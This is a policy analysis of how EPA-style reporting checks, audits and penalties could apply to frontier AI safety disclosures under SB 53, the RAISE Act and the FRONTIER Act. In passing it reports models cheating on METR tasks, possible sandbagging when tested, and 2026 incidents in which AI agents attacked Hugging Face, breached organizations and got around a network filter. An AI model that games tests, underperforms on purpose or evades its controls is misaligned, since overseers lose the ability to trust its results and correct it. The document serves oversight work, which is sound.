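EPA also set up a way to use outside measurements directly. Its Super Emitter Program, finalized in 2024 as part of its methane limits for the oil and gas industry, lets EPA-approved groups use aircraft or satellites to look for methane leaks of at least 100 kilograms an hour. The groups send their evidence to EPA, which checks it and notifies the site's owner. The owner then has five days to start investigating and 15 days to report back. An owner that confirms the leak must also consider it when preparing its GHGRP report.

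A single flight can't establish a year's emissions, but the program only needs it to show that a very large leak is happening now. The company then has to find out where the leak came from and how long it lasted. The program doesn't cover landfills, even though Cusworth and colleagues found that strong plumes lasted longer there than at oil and gas sites.

Neither change has had much effect on the reports so far. Most of the new formulas first apply to emissions in 2025, and EPA has postponed the reports for that year. If EPA finalizes its September 2025 proposal before those reports are due, landfills will never have to use the new formulas in a federal report, and oil and gas companies won't have to until 2034. In July 2025 EPA postponed the Super Emitter Program until January 2027, while it reconsiders the methane limits that the program is part of.

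## Prescribed methods and automatic checks for AI safety disclosures

Landfills and fertilizer plants reported far too little methane even though most of them had probably followed EPA's formulas. Because the formulas were public, researchers could work out which ones were inaccurate, and EPA could start correcting them. The new laws on frontier AI require companies to publish safety assessments but mostly don't tell them how to run the tests, so the laws resemble TRI more than the GHGRP.

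### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

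New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, now follows the California law closely, but it allows only 72 hours for an incident report and requires large developers to register with the state. Illinois's SB 315 addresses similar issues. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office groups it with the other two as "closely related State frontier-safety statutes".

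That summary describes the main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive companies' reports. Any company above 10^26 operations would count as a frontier developer. A large one would also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. Very large developers would need an outside assessor as well. These are the bill's main disclosures:

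| Disclosure | Who | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Published, then reviewed every year | Risk thresholds, how the company tests whether a model crosses them, security, response to incidents |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Eleven items, including intended uses, restrictions, and each catastrophic risk assessment with its results |
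| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred | The date, why the incident is critical, whether it involved internal use |
| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Normally every three months | Catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped with a weapon, carried out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

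The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

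Companies could redact the public versions to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They would have to justify each redaction publicly and send Commerce an unredacted copy. The bill would ban knowingly inaccurate statements in a transparency report, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That ban wouldn't cover frameworks or incident reports, although the general federal law against lying to the government would presumably cover anything filed with Commerce.

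### Where the federal bill stands

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. The House referred it that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have limited state laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

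The main dispute has been over state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the ban was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

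The proposal was still an outline at the end of November, and Trahan hadn't released the full bill text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

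H.R. 9925 will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first, but Congress will probably return to the subject because Democrats won the House in November. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the party's House leadership, is drafting a separate testing and disclosure bill that would also leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

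A federal minimum leaves open who decides whether a state law is more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. For example, a state law might allow more time for incident reports than the federal law but cover more kinds of incident. Companies would also have to track several sets of forms. But duplicate reports are useful because EPA catches some false figures by comparing what a plant told two different agencies.

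### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on September 3, 2026. It reports that the model scored 62.7 percent under one harness and 99.9 percent under another.

A harness is the software that sets a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one came from its Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long session. ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure, while OpenAI said Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3".

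Both scores are accurate, so a ban on false statements wouldn't stop a company from publishing whichever one it preferred. The choice affects the result far more than it did at the gas plant, where switching from a default heat content to a measured one changed the result by 2.3 percent. The effect is closer to that at the landfills, where one permitted equation gave about four times the emissions of the other.

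A plant nearly always looks better when it reports lower emissions, but an AI company may want a high score on one test and a low score on another. A high score for general reasoning attracts customers, while a high score for skill at cyberattacks could oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release. It could use its best harness for the reasoning test and a basic one for the cyberattack test without reporting a false number.

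The same problem would arise in a test of catastrophic risk, which ARC-AGI-3 is not. A regulator needs a standard harness to compare companies, but a stronger harness is more informative about how dangerous a model could be, because a capable attacker would use one too. A rule could require both scores, which would mean running the test twice.

The FRONTIER Act would require a company to publish its risk assessment results, but it doesn't mention harnesses. It would let the Under Secretary set "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports, which may be enough authority to require companies to identify the harnesses they used. TRI offers a simple precedent, since facilities report a code that shows how they estimated each release. An AI version would need more detail, such as the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

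### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here, P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a skilled person needs, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

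In June 2026, METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ because METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, in different ways. METR got the lowest figure by counting those attempts as failures and the highest by counting them as successes. It presumably got the middle figure by leaving them out.

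Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems fair, since the model hasn't done the task. But the model might have been able to do it without cheating, and finding a flaw in the scoring software can itself take skill. Excluding these attempts is a reasonable compromise unless the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, in which case its remaining results will overstate its ability.

The highest horizon is at least 24 times the lowest, though the underlying success rates may differ much less. If k is 1, the model would complete about 41 percent of 16-hour tasks with a horizon of 11.3 hours, 82 percent with a horizon of 71 hours, and 94 percent with a horizon of 270 hours. The success rate slightly more than doubles, but the horizon grows much faster because the curve is flat near the top. METR had already warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks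 couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 71-hour and 270-hour horizons are mostly extrapolation.

A prescribed rule for handling cheating would have produced one number that readers could compare with the next model's, but they would not have seen how much the result depended on the rule. METR did better by publishing all three numbers, and a government form could have a box for each.

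### Should an agency prescribe the tests?

A prescribed method would help most with enforcement. The FRONTIER Act bans knowingly inaccurate statements, and it is hard to prove that a score is inaccurate if several scores could be correct. With a prescribed method, a company that reported 30 percent when its own records showed 45 would clearly be wrong. Without one, the agency would have to argue that the company's method was unreasonable, as EPA has to do with a TRI estimate.

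It would also make trends easier to interpret. If a company's new model scores lower than its old one on a dangerous skill, outsiders would want to know whether the model or the test changed.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is probably the easiest AI quantity to prescribe a method for. The FRONTIER Act covers all frontier developers on the basis of this number but doesn't specify how to calculate it. Suppose a company trains a model for 150 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips averaged 40 percent of their maximum speed, the total is 1.04 × 10^26, just over the threshold. At 38 percent, it is 0.98 × 10^26, and the company wouldn't have to report. The company could also estimate the total from the model's design, usually by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use and the amount of training text. A standard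 formula would settle which estimate counts, and cloud bills or chip records could confirm the inputs.

The largest companies are probably so far above the threshold that the formula wouldn't matter to them. It would matter to smaller developers near the threshold, much as calculation methods matter to a plant that emits about 25,000 tonnes.

Safety tests are harder to prescribe because they go out of date quickly. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. The best score was 30 percent in July and 62.7 percent on the standard harness in September. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, about as long as that rise took. An agency that chose a test at the start of that period might have to replace it soon after the rule took effect.

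EPA took nearly two years to revise its oil and gas formulas. The old formulas remained useful in the meantime because burning a cubic foot of gas still gave off the same amount of carbon dioxide. By contrast, once every new AI model passes a test, the test can no longer show which of them is more capable.

Companies may also train their models on a published test, or on similar material, which raises scores without an equal gain in ability. Keeping the test secret reduces this problem, but outsiders can't repeat a secret test. EPA can publish its combustion formulas without this problem because publishing them doesn't change how gas burns.

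A more basic objection is that many risks have no agreed measure. EPA can debate how to estimate methane emissions, but everyone agrees on what a tonne is. The risk that a model will escape its developer's control has no comparable unit. A company can count how many questions about dangerous viruses a model answers correctly, but no established factor converts that count into a chance of 50 deaths. If an agency invented one, every company could apply it correctly and still report a wrong figure, as the fertilizer plants did.

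Prescribed methods would therefore probably work best in a narrower role than they have in the GHGRP. An agency could fix the definition of training compute and the details companies must give about every test, but let the tests change. It could also publish a short list of standard tests, update it without a new rule each time, and ask companies to run both the old and new versions for one round to show how much of a change in scores came from the new test. Reports wouldn't be fully comparable, because companies could still choose some of their own tests, but a list fixed in regulation would become less useful for comparison each year.

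### Missing items and missing reports

EPA's filing tool blocks a greenhouse gas report that lacks a required item, and a similar check would be easy to apply to AI transparency reports. The FRONTIER Act requires eleven kinds of information in a transparency report, and software could check that each is there. It could also compare the report with the company's framework. If a company promises in its framework to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but reports results for only the first two, it should have to explain the omission.

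The software would need both documents in a standard form. The bill calls for a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but only for the "summaries described in this subsection", and the subsection describes a report, not summaries. The Under Secretary or Congress would have to clarify whether the requirement covers the report. Otherwise, a company could publish a long PDF with the important result in a chart.

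Incident reports have a more serious gap. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, but the only date the bill requires in the report is the date of the incident. If a model evades its controls on June 1 and the developer finds out on June 20, a report on June 22 is on time. The report would look the same if the developer had found out on June 2 and waited almost three weeks. The Under Secretary can add items to the form, and the date of discovery should be one of the first.

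Completeness checks work only on reports that companies submit. Finding missing transparency reports should be fairly easy, because companies advertise new models and Commerce could compare their announcements with its files. But the bill doesn't require transparency reports for models that a company uses only internally. These models should appear in the company's quarterly summary, but an outsider may have no way of knowing they exist.

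### EPA's five checks on AI reports

In an AI report, EPA's range check could catch a success rate of 107 percent or an incident dated next month. It would be less useful for figures that are possible but surprising. A range based on ARC-AGI-3 results in March 2026 would have flagged every leading score since, and a range wide enough to allow for that kind of progress would accept almost any score.

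The statistical check needs many similar reporters, and there may not be enough of them. With n reporters, the furthest that one can be from the average, measured in standard deviations, is:

(n − 1) / √n

Among five companies, no company's figure can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the average, because an extreme figure raises both the average and the spread. If four companies each report one serious test failure and the fifth reports 100, the fifth is still only 1.79 standard deviations away. A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average, so it cannot flag any company unless at least 11 report.

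Other rules can avoid this problem by comparing each company with the median. But the median of five companies is still a weak guide to what is normal, particularly if they use different harnesses. An agency might do better to look for outliers among one company's many test runs, if it had access to them.

The algorithm check, which compares related figures in the same report, would transfer well to AI safety disclosures. If a test has 40 tasks and the model tries each one once, its score must be a multiple of 2.5 percent. A company that reports 64 percent has either made a mistake, or given partial credit or run some tasks more than once without saying so. Software can also check whether the averages follow from the individual results.

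The software could also check a report's logic. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent on a cyberattack test. If its report lists a score of 55 percent and no safeguards, either the report is incomplete or the company has broken its promise. In an incident report, the software could prompt a company to explain why it had classed a problem with an unreleased model as unrelated to internal use.

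An agency could check AI companies' disclosures against outside data, as EPA does. It could compare an incident reported to the federal government with the version the company gave California or New York, or compare the test scores in a company's report with those published by ARC Prize or METR. The FRONTIER Act would also let members of the public report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary. If a hacked company reported an attack by a model and the developer had filed nothing, the mismatch would be worth investigating. This could be a stronger check than comparing two reports from the same company, as EPA often has to do. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review developers' incident reports but only permits a review of the public's, so whether public reports are reviewed might depend on how many staff are available.

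The year-to-year check also works for AI disclosures, although it often makes more sense to compare one model with the next. Sharp rises in ability are common, so flagging them would mostly produce false alarms. Unexplained falls deserve more attention. If a company's new model is better at programming than the last one but much worse at finding security flaws, the company may have trained it to refuse security tasks, used a weaker test harness, or tested it carelessly.

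The software should also flag any test that a company has stopped reporting, which only requires comparing two lists of tests. In Massachusetts, part of the apparent drop in toxic releases came from facilities that fell below the reporting threshold and stopped filing. An AI company could similarly seem safer by dropping a test on which its last model did badly. The software could also flag a quarterly summary that repeats the previous one word for word, as EPA looks for TRI facilities that report identical quantities for years.

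Automation would save less labor in checking AI safety disclosures than it does at EPA, which receives more than 8,000 reports and can't read them all closely. A small team could read every transparency report from a few developers. Software would help mainly by applying the same checks to every company within minutes, which could matter when a report and a model come out on the same day.

### Why digit tests won't help much

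Benford's law works only for large sets of figures that span several powers of ten. Test scores run from 0 to 100 percent, and strong models' scores on an old test may nearly all start with 9, so accurately reported scores would fail a first-digit check.

Incident reports might contain more suitable numbers, such as financial losses, but there would probably be too few to test. Suppose Commerce received 40 loss estimates in a year. Benford's law predicts that about 12 would start with 1. Under the z-statistic cutoff of 2.8 for a test of all nine digits, the agency would have reason for suspicion only if three or fewer started with 1, or if 21 or more did. A company could therefore invent several of the figures without being noticed.

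Detailed test logs could supply enough numbers for a check of digit patterns, because a single test can involve thousands of runs with very different lengths and costs. But a company that fabricated logs with software could easily make the digits match the expected pattern.

### Recalculating a score from confidential logs

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would get an unredacted copy of any report a company had redacted, but it wouldn't automatically get the evidence behind the scores. That evidence is mostly in test logs, which record what the model saw and did in each attempt. Companies have good reasons to withhold them. Logs from a biological weapons test may contain dangerous instructions, and other logs may reveal trade secrets or the answers to a test that must stay secret.

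Something like EPA's inputs verification tool could check a score without collecting the logs, though the FRONTIER Act doesn't require this. For example, suppose a company gives a model five attempts at each of 200 hacking tasks, for 1,000 runs in total, and reports a success rate of 25 percent.

1. Before the test, the agency specifies the program that will calculate the score, the settings that each log must record, and the rule for cheating.
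2. The harness saves a log of every run, including the version of the model, the time, the settings and the outcome.
3. The company runs the agency's program on its own computers. The program checks that all 1,000 logs are there and that the settings match.
4. The program finds 300 honest successes, 100 cheats and 600 failures. With cheats counted as failures, it calculates a score of 30 percent.
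5. It sends the agency that score, the 5-point discrepancy with the reported figure, and a count of any missing runs. It doesn't send the logs.
6. The company explains the discrepancy or corrects its report, and keeps the logs for an inspector.

The program could also send the agency scores calculated under other rules for counting cheating. In this example, the success rate would be 33 percent if attempts that involved cheating were left out and 40 percent if they were counted as successes. The agency would see how much the success rate depended on the rule, as METR's readers did.

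EPA considered software that companies would install themselves but rejected it, partly because thousands of them would have had to keep it updated. That objection is much weaker for a few AI companies with many software engineers. EPA was also concerned about whether a company was running the right version, and that concern would remain because those engineers could alter the software.

The design could improve on EPA's tool by sending the agency a cryptographic hash of the logs. The hash is a short code calculated from the logs, and changing even one character in them produces a different code. The agency couldn't reconstruct the logs from the hash, but an inspector could later use it to check that the company had kept them unchanged.

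### What recalculation would miss

The program would catch arithmetic errors, missing runs and scores that didn't match the logs. It would have to accept the logs' contents as accurate, just as EPA's tool accepts the amount of gas an engineer enters.

A company could run a whole test several times and submit only the logs with the result it liked. With a true success rate of 30 percent and 1,000 independent runs per test, the lowest of five repeats would average about 28.3 percent, so chance alone wouldn't help the company much. With only 40 runs per test, the lowest of five would average about 21.6 percent. Choosing among harnesses could change the result much more, as the 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 shows. The agency could require companies to register each test before starting it, which would make discarded results easier to notice, but companies could still practice without registering.

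Fabricated logs are harder to deal with. The gas plant's supplier has its own record of the sale, but a company that tests its own model on its own computers may have the only record of what happened. An AI model could write thousands of believable logs. The hash would show that nobody had changed them since the company submitted them, but not whether they were true when submitted.

Someone could also test a weaker version of the model than the one the company releases, or mislabel the model in the logs. The model might also perform below its real ability if it detected that it was being tested. The logs would then be genuine and the recalculated score would match the reported one, but both scores would understate what the model can do. The program also couldn't determine whether a 200-task hacking test is a useful measure of the risk of a billion-dollar attack.

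Deciding which runs involved cheating also takes judgment. In the example, a person or another AI system had already marked the 100 cheating runs for the program. If the company had missed half of them and counted those 50 as honest successes, the program would have calculated the same wrong figure as the company, 35 percent.

Recalculation is even less useful for incidents, because most incident reports contain no score. An agency can ask for the computer records behind a report, but a company that never noticed its model had evaded a control won't have filed a report.

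## Audits, outside testing and penalties for AI safety disclosures

An auditor who reads internal records and interviews staff might find an incident that a company never reported, which software can't do. EPA decided against routine audits for the GHGRP partly because the program has more than 8,000 reporters. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator could examine each company every year.

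### A few companies instead of 8,000

One hundred inspections a year would reach 1.25 percent of GHGRP reporters, but they would be enough to inspect each of five AI developers 20 times, which makes deterrence much easier. If a developer is inspected once a year and the inspection has a one-in-four chance of exposing a particular lie, the penalty has to be four times the gain from lying to deter it. If the developer had only a 1.25 percent chance of being inspected, as a GHGRP reporter would, the penalty would have to be 320 times the gain.

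Cost is also a weaker objection. Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million. Five audits would cost about as much as EPA spends on the whole GHGRP, but paying for one would add less than 0.1% to the spending of a company that puts $3 billion a year into AI development.

EPA's worry about delay applies differently to AI companies, which may replace a model in the three to six months that verification took in other greenhouse gas programs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, more than 40 researchers in all, warns that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each conclusion state its assumptions and expire when those stop being true. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, but tests of a particular model have to happen close to its release.

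The small number of companies makes EPA's other main objection, conflict of interest, more serious. If five developers each hire a different audit firm that has no other clients, each firm gets all its income from one developer. Even a firm that audits all five for equal fees gets a fifth of its income from each. A greenhouse gas verifier that loses one cement plant can look for another, but an AI auditor that loses a client may be unable to replace it.

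Accreditation remains a problem too. EPA thought it would take several years to build a system of verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules. But the duty to hire a licensed verifier wouldn't begin until a year after the first license went to a firm with room for a client, so it would never begin if no firm qualified.

### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

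The bill would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO) to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

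If a company promised to test every new model for hacking ability, the yearly auditor would check whether the company ran the tests. The IVO would ask whether the tests were hard enough and whether the company's safeguards matched the results.

The developer would choose and pay both. The yearly auditor and the developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings. These rules are sensible, but the developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Gujarat's old system gave plants the same choice, and its auditors falsely passed many of them.

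The rules for IVOs are stricter. An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. It would have to disclose its funding sources and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's license if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

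That last rule gives IVOs a good reason to put warnings in writing. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress every year on how independent the IVOs were and whether there were enough of them. These reports could reveal that one IVO got most of its money from one developer, but the bill doesn't require GAO to repeat any assessments. Commerce could order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, though the bill doesn't require it to do so regularly or to use a different IVO.

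Re-checking an IVO's work would also be harder than re-checking an auditor's in Gujarat, where engineers could repeat a chimney reading. An IVO would have to judge whether a model's safeguards were strong enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could disagree completely about that, so it would be hard to tell whether a lenient verdict was sincere.

A developer's victims could sue an IVO only over death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, so they would have little recourse against a careless IVO. The bill would ban IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything material in their reports, but its section on IVOs sets no fine for doing so, which leaves loss of the license as the main threat.

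### Government examiners and other designs

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market for private verifiers yet. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* compares these examiners to the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks. The examiners would test each company's models and inspect its safety practices.

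Private verifiers would join later, and only for risks where the government had certified that there were enough qualified firms. In the second phase, a developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk, and the government would examine the same area itself. In the third phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The government would still do some examinations and would always decide whether a framework was adequate.

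Developers would pay for the private examinations through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also rotate verifiers, restrict staff from moving between verifiers and developers, and limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one company. That limit would need to be set carefully because there are so few developers. At 25 percent, a verifier would need at least four clients, which could be nearly the whole industry.

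ARI would investigate any marked difference between two examinations of the same company. ARI's design is the closest of these to the Gujarat reform, which combined assigned auditors, central payment and repeated readings. But the developer would still choose half of its private verifiers in the third phase, and ARI doesn't propose a bonus for accuracy.

The first phase has a different weakness in that nobody regularly re-checks the government. It also depends on a regulator that can attract people the AI companies want to hire, and keep them when its budget or leadership changes. EPA's recent staff losses show how hard that can be.

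Brundage and colleagues concentrate on how much an audit can establish. They define four assurance levels:

- **Level 1** is the best that outside assessors of AI companies do now, and they recommend it as the baseline.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and looks at the whole company. They recommend it soon for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** aren't feasible yet. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

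Even a good audit today can't rule out deliberate deception, because an auditor who reads 1,000 test logs still has to trust that the company hasn't hidden others.

They also want standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a favorable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't choose one. Some of the authors work for organizations that test AI models or insure against AI risks, and might gain from more auditing. Not every author endorses every claim.

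| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | No regular re-check |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, among licensed firms | Developer | Commerce, if it orders a new assessment |
| ARI, first phase | Government does the examination | Government | No regular re-check |
| ARI, third phase | Developer chooses one, government assigns one | Developer, through the regulator's fund | The other verifier and the government |
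| Brundage and colleagues | Standard terms to prevent shopping | Undecided | An "auditor of auditors" |

State laws may provide the first practical experience with AI audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which could help companies and the public find out who is doing this work but doesn't by itself change who picks or pays the auditor.

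Any of these designs could add a cheap version of Gujarat's repeated readings. AI tests are in one respect easier to repeat than pollution readings, because a company can store the exact model it tested. Suppose it reported a 25 percent success rate on hacking tasks from 1,000 runs, and a second team got 30 percent from another 1,000. If the runs were independent, two teams testing the same model honestly would get results at least five points apart only about once in 80 attempts. With 40 runs each, a five-point difference would be common, so the second team would need a large enough sample.

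### What outsiders can test

Once a company sells access to a model, anyone can test it without the company's permission, much as Zhou and colleagues measured fertilizer plants' emissions from public roads. Suppose a company reports that its model refuses 98 percent of requests to write malicious software. A researcher who sends 500 similar requests should get about 10 answers. If she gets 60, either her requests differ from the company's or the company's figure is wrong, and the company should have to explain.

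But she can test only the product on sale. If the model refuses to help with hacking, she learns that the safeguard worked on her requests, but not whether the model could do the hacking without it. That matters because a thief could steal the model and remove the safeguard. To test for that ability, she needs a version without the safeguard, which usually only the company can give her.

Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually give outside groups access to confidential information under individual contracts, and can influence what the groups examine, when they examine it and what they publish. An independent group working under such a contract may be in much the same position as an auditor whom the company pays.

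A company may change a model or the software around it several times after release, so a researcher's test in November could give a different result from the company's test in September even if both were accurate. Researchers need to record which version they test, and companies should keep old versions available for re-testing.

Employees can reveal things that no outside test would, such as a discarded result or a manager who ignored a warning. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. ARI would also give whistleblowers legal protection and let their reports trigger an examination. The FRONTIER Act would let the public report incidents to Commerce confidentially, and employees could presumably do the same.

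Confidentiality is hard to guarantee in such a small industry, though. If only four people knew about a failed test, the company could probably guess who reported it. An employee may feel safer if an auditor interviews all four anyway.

### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be taking an isolated test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report and Fortune's coverage that month.

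Hugging Face reported the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. Under a rule like the one in the FRONTIER Act, if the 72 hours had started on July 20, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 23, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure.

Outside detection worked here because the company the agents attacked had its own computers and records, and had reasons to complain. But the company's records alone would probably not have revealed how the agents organized the attack. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

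Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents on July 30. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that three of its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In one case, a malicious software package ran on 15 systems. The public learned of the oldest incident three to four months after it happened.

That delay alone doesn't show that Anthropic broke a 72-hour rule or would have broken one. The company might not have discovered an April breach until July. To tell, an outsider would need the date of discovery, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't explicitly require incident reports to include.

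OpenAI reported a smaller incident much faster. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent a question to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident by September 25. The chatbot's owner might have had a record of the question but would have had little reason to think anything was wrong.

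We can't tell from these cases how long disclosure usually takes, because we know only about the incidents that someone disclosed. The FRONTIER Act counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, but its definitions don't include the phrase. What OpenAI's agents did in July seems to fit any ordinary meaning of it, but a developer could argue that a model that attacked a real company during a badly configured test had only followed its instructions.

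### What nobody outside can see

Satellites can detect methane from a landfill whether or not the manager reports it, but an unreleased AI model gives off no comparable signal. A company might use one for months to write software and design its successors, and outsiders would notice only if it affected someone else's systems or an employee talked.

The FRONTIER Act would also let a company delay its public transparency report if it supplied a model to a customer under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. Commerce would still get the report, but independent researchers might not know there was a model to test.

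Checking internal use therefore requires access to the company. The bill's IVOs would have to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to include it. ARI also proposes that developers report quarterly on how much of their AI research was automated. It prefers figures an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person reviewed.

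Outside records can confirm the computing power, but the review rate is easier to inflate. If an employee approves 400 changes in an hour, the log may list all of them as reviewed by a person, even though nine seconds is too little time to review a change properly. An examiner could give the same employee a few changes with deliberate faults and count how many the employee approves.

### What penalties attach to

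The FRONTIER Act would punish a missing report more readily than a wrong one. These are the main rules:

| What the company does | Can it be fined? |
|---|---|
| Publishes no transparency report, or reports an incident late | Yes |
| Fails to follow its own safety framework | Yes, if it is a large developer |
| Makes an innocent or careless mistake in a transparency report | Not under the ban on false statements |
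| Knowingly makes a false statement in a transparency report | Yes |
| Files false information in its yearly registration | Yes, and the bill doesn't say it must have known |
| Makes a material misrepresentation in its formal response to an IVO's assessment | Yes, and the bill doesn't say it must have known |

A missing transparency report is also the easiest violation to prove, because model releases are public. A missing incident report is harder to prove because its deadline depends on what the company knew. A company that monitors its models badly may learn of fewer incidents and so owe fewer reports. But a large developer's framework would have to explain how it identifies incidents, and an auditor could check whether the developer had followed that procedure.

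A rule against knowingly false statements doesn't cover careless errors. Suppose an engineer accidentally leaves 200 failed safety tests out of a spreadsheet, and nobody checks it. The published result is wrong, but the company didn't knowingly lie. Boeing's inflated chromium figures were a similar kind of mistake. California's SB 53 is stricter on paper because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not the company knew they were false. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a company that never checked its spreadsheet might find that exemption hard to claim.

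A reasonable argument against fining honest mistakes is that a company that fears a fine for every wrong number will publish fewer numbers. The FRONTIER Act would make that easy, because a transparency report has to include "information relating to" each required subject, and a company could try to satisfy that with a vague sentence. It might be better to fine companies for failing to correct a mistake within a fixed time after someone points it out, like the 45 days that EPA gives GHGRP reporters.

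The bill also bans knowingly conveying a false impression in a transparency report. This might cover a company that published a reassuring test score and left out a worrying one from the same week, even if the published score was accurate. The agency would have to prove that the company knew the report was misleading, which would probably take evidence beyond the scores themselves, such as internal emails.

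### Leniency for companies that correct themselves

ARI would protect a developer that in good faith found and corrected an error in its filings on automated research. It would penalize knowingly false statements, but never a truthful disclosure alone. The FRONTIER Act does not explicitly reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations, although companies could amend their incident reports and a court could impose less than the maximum fine.

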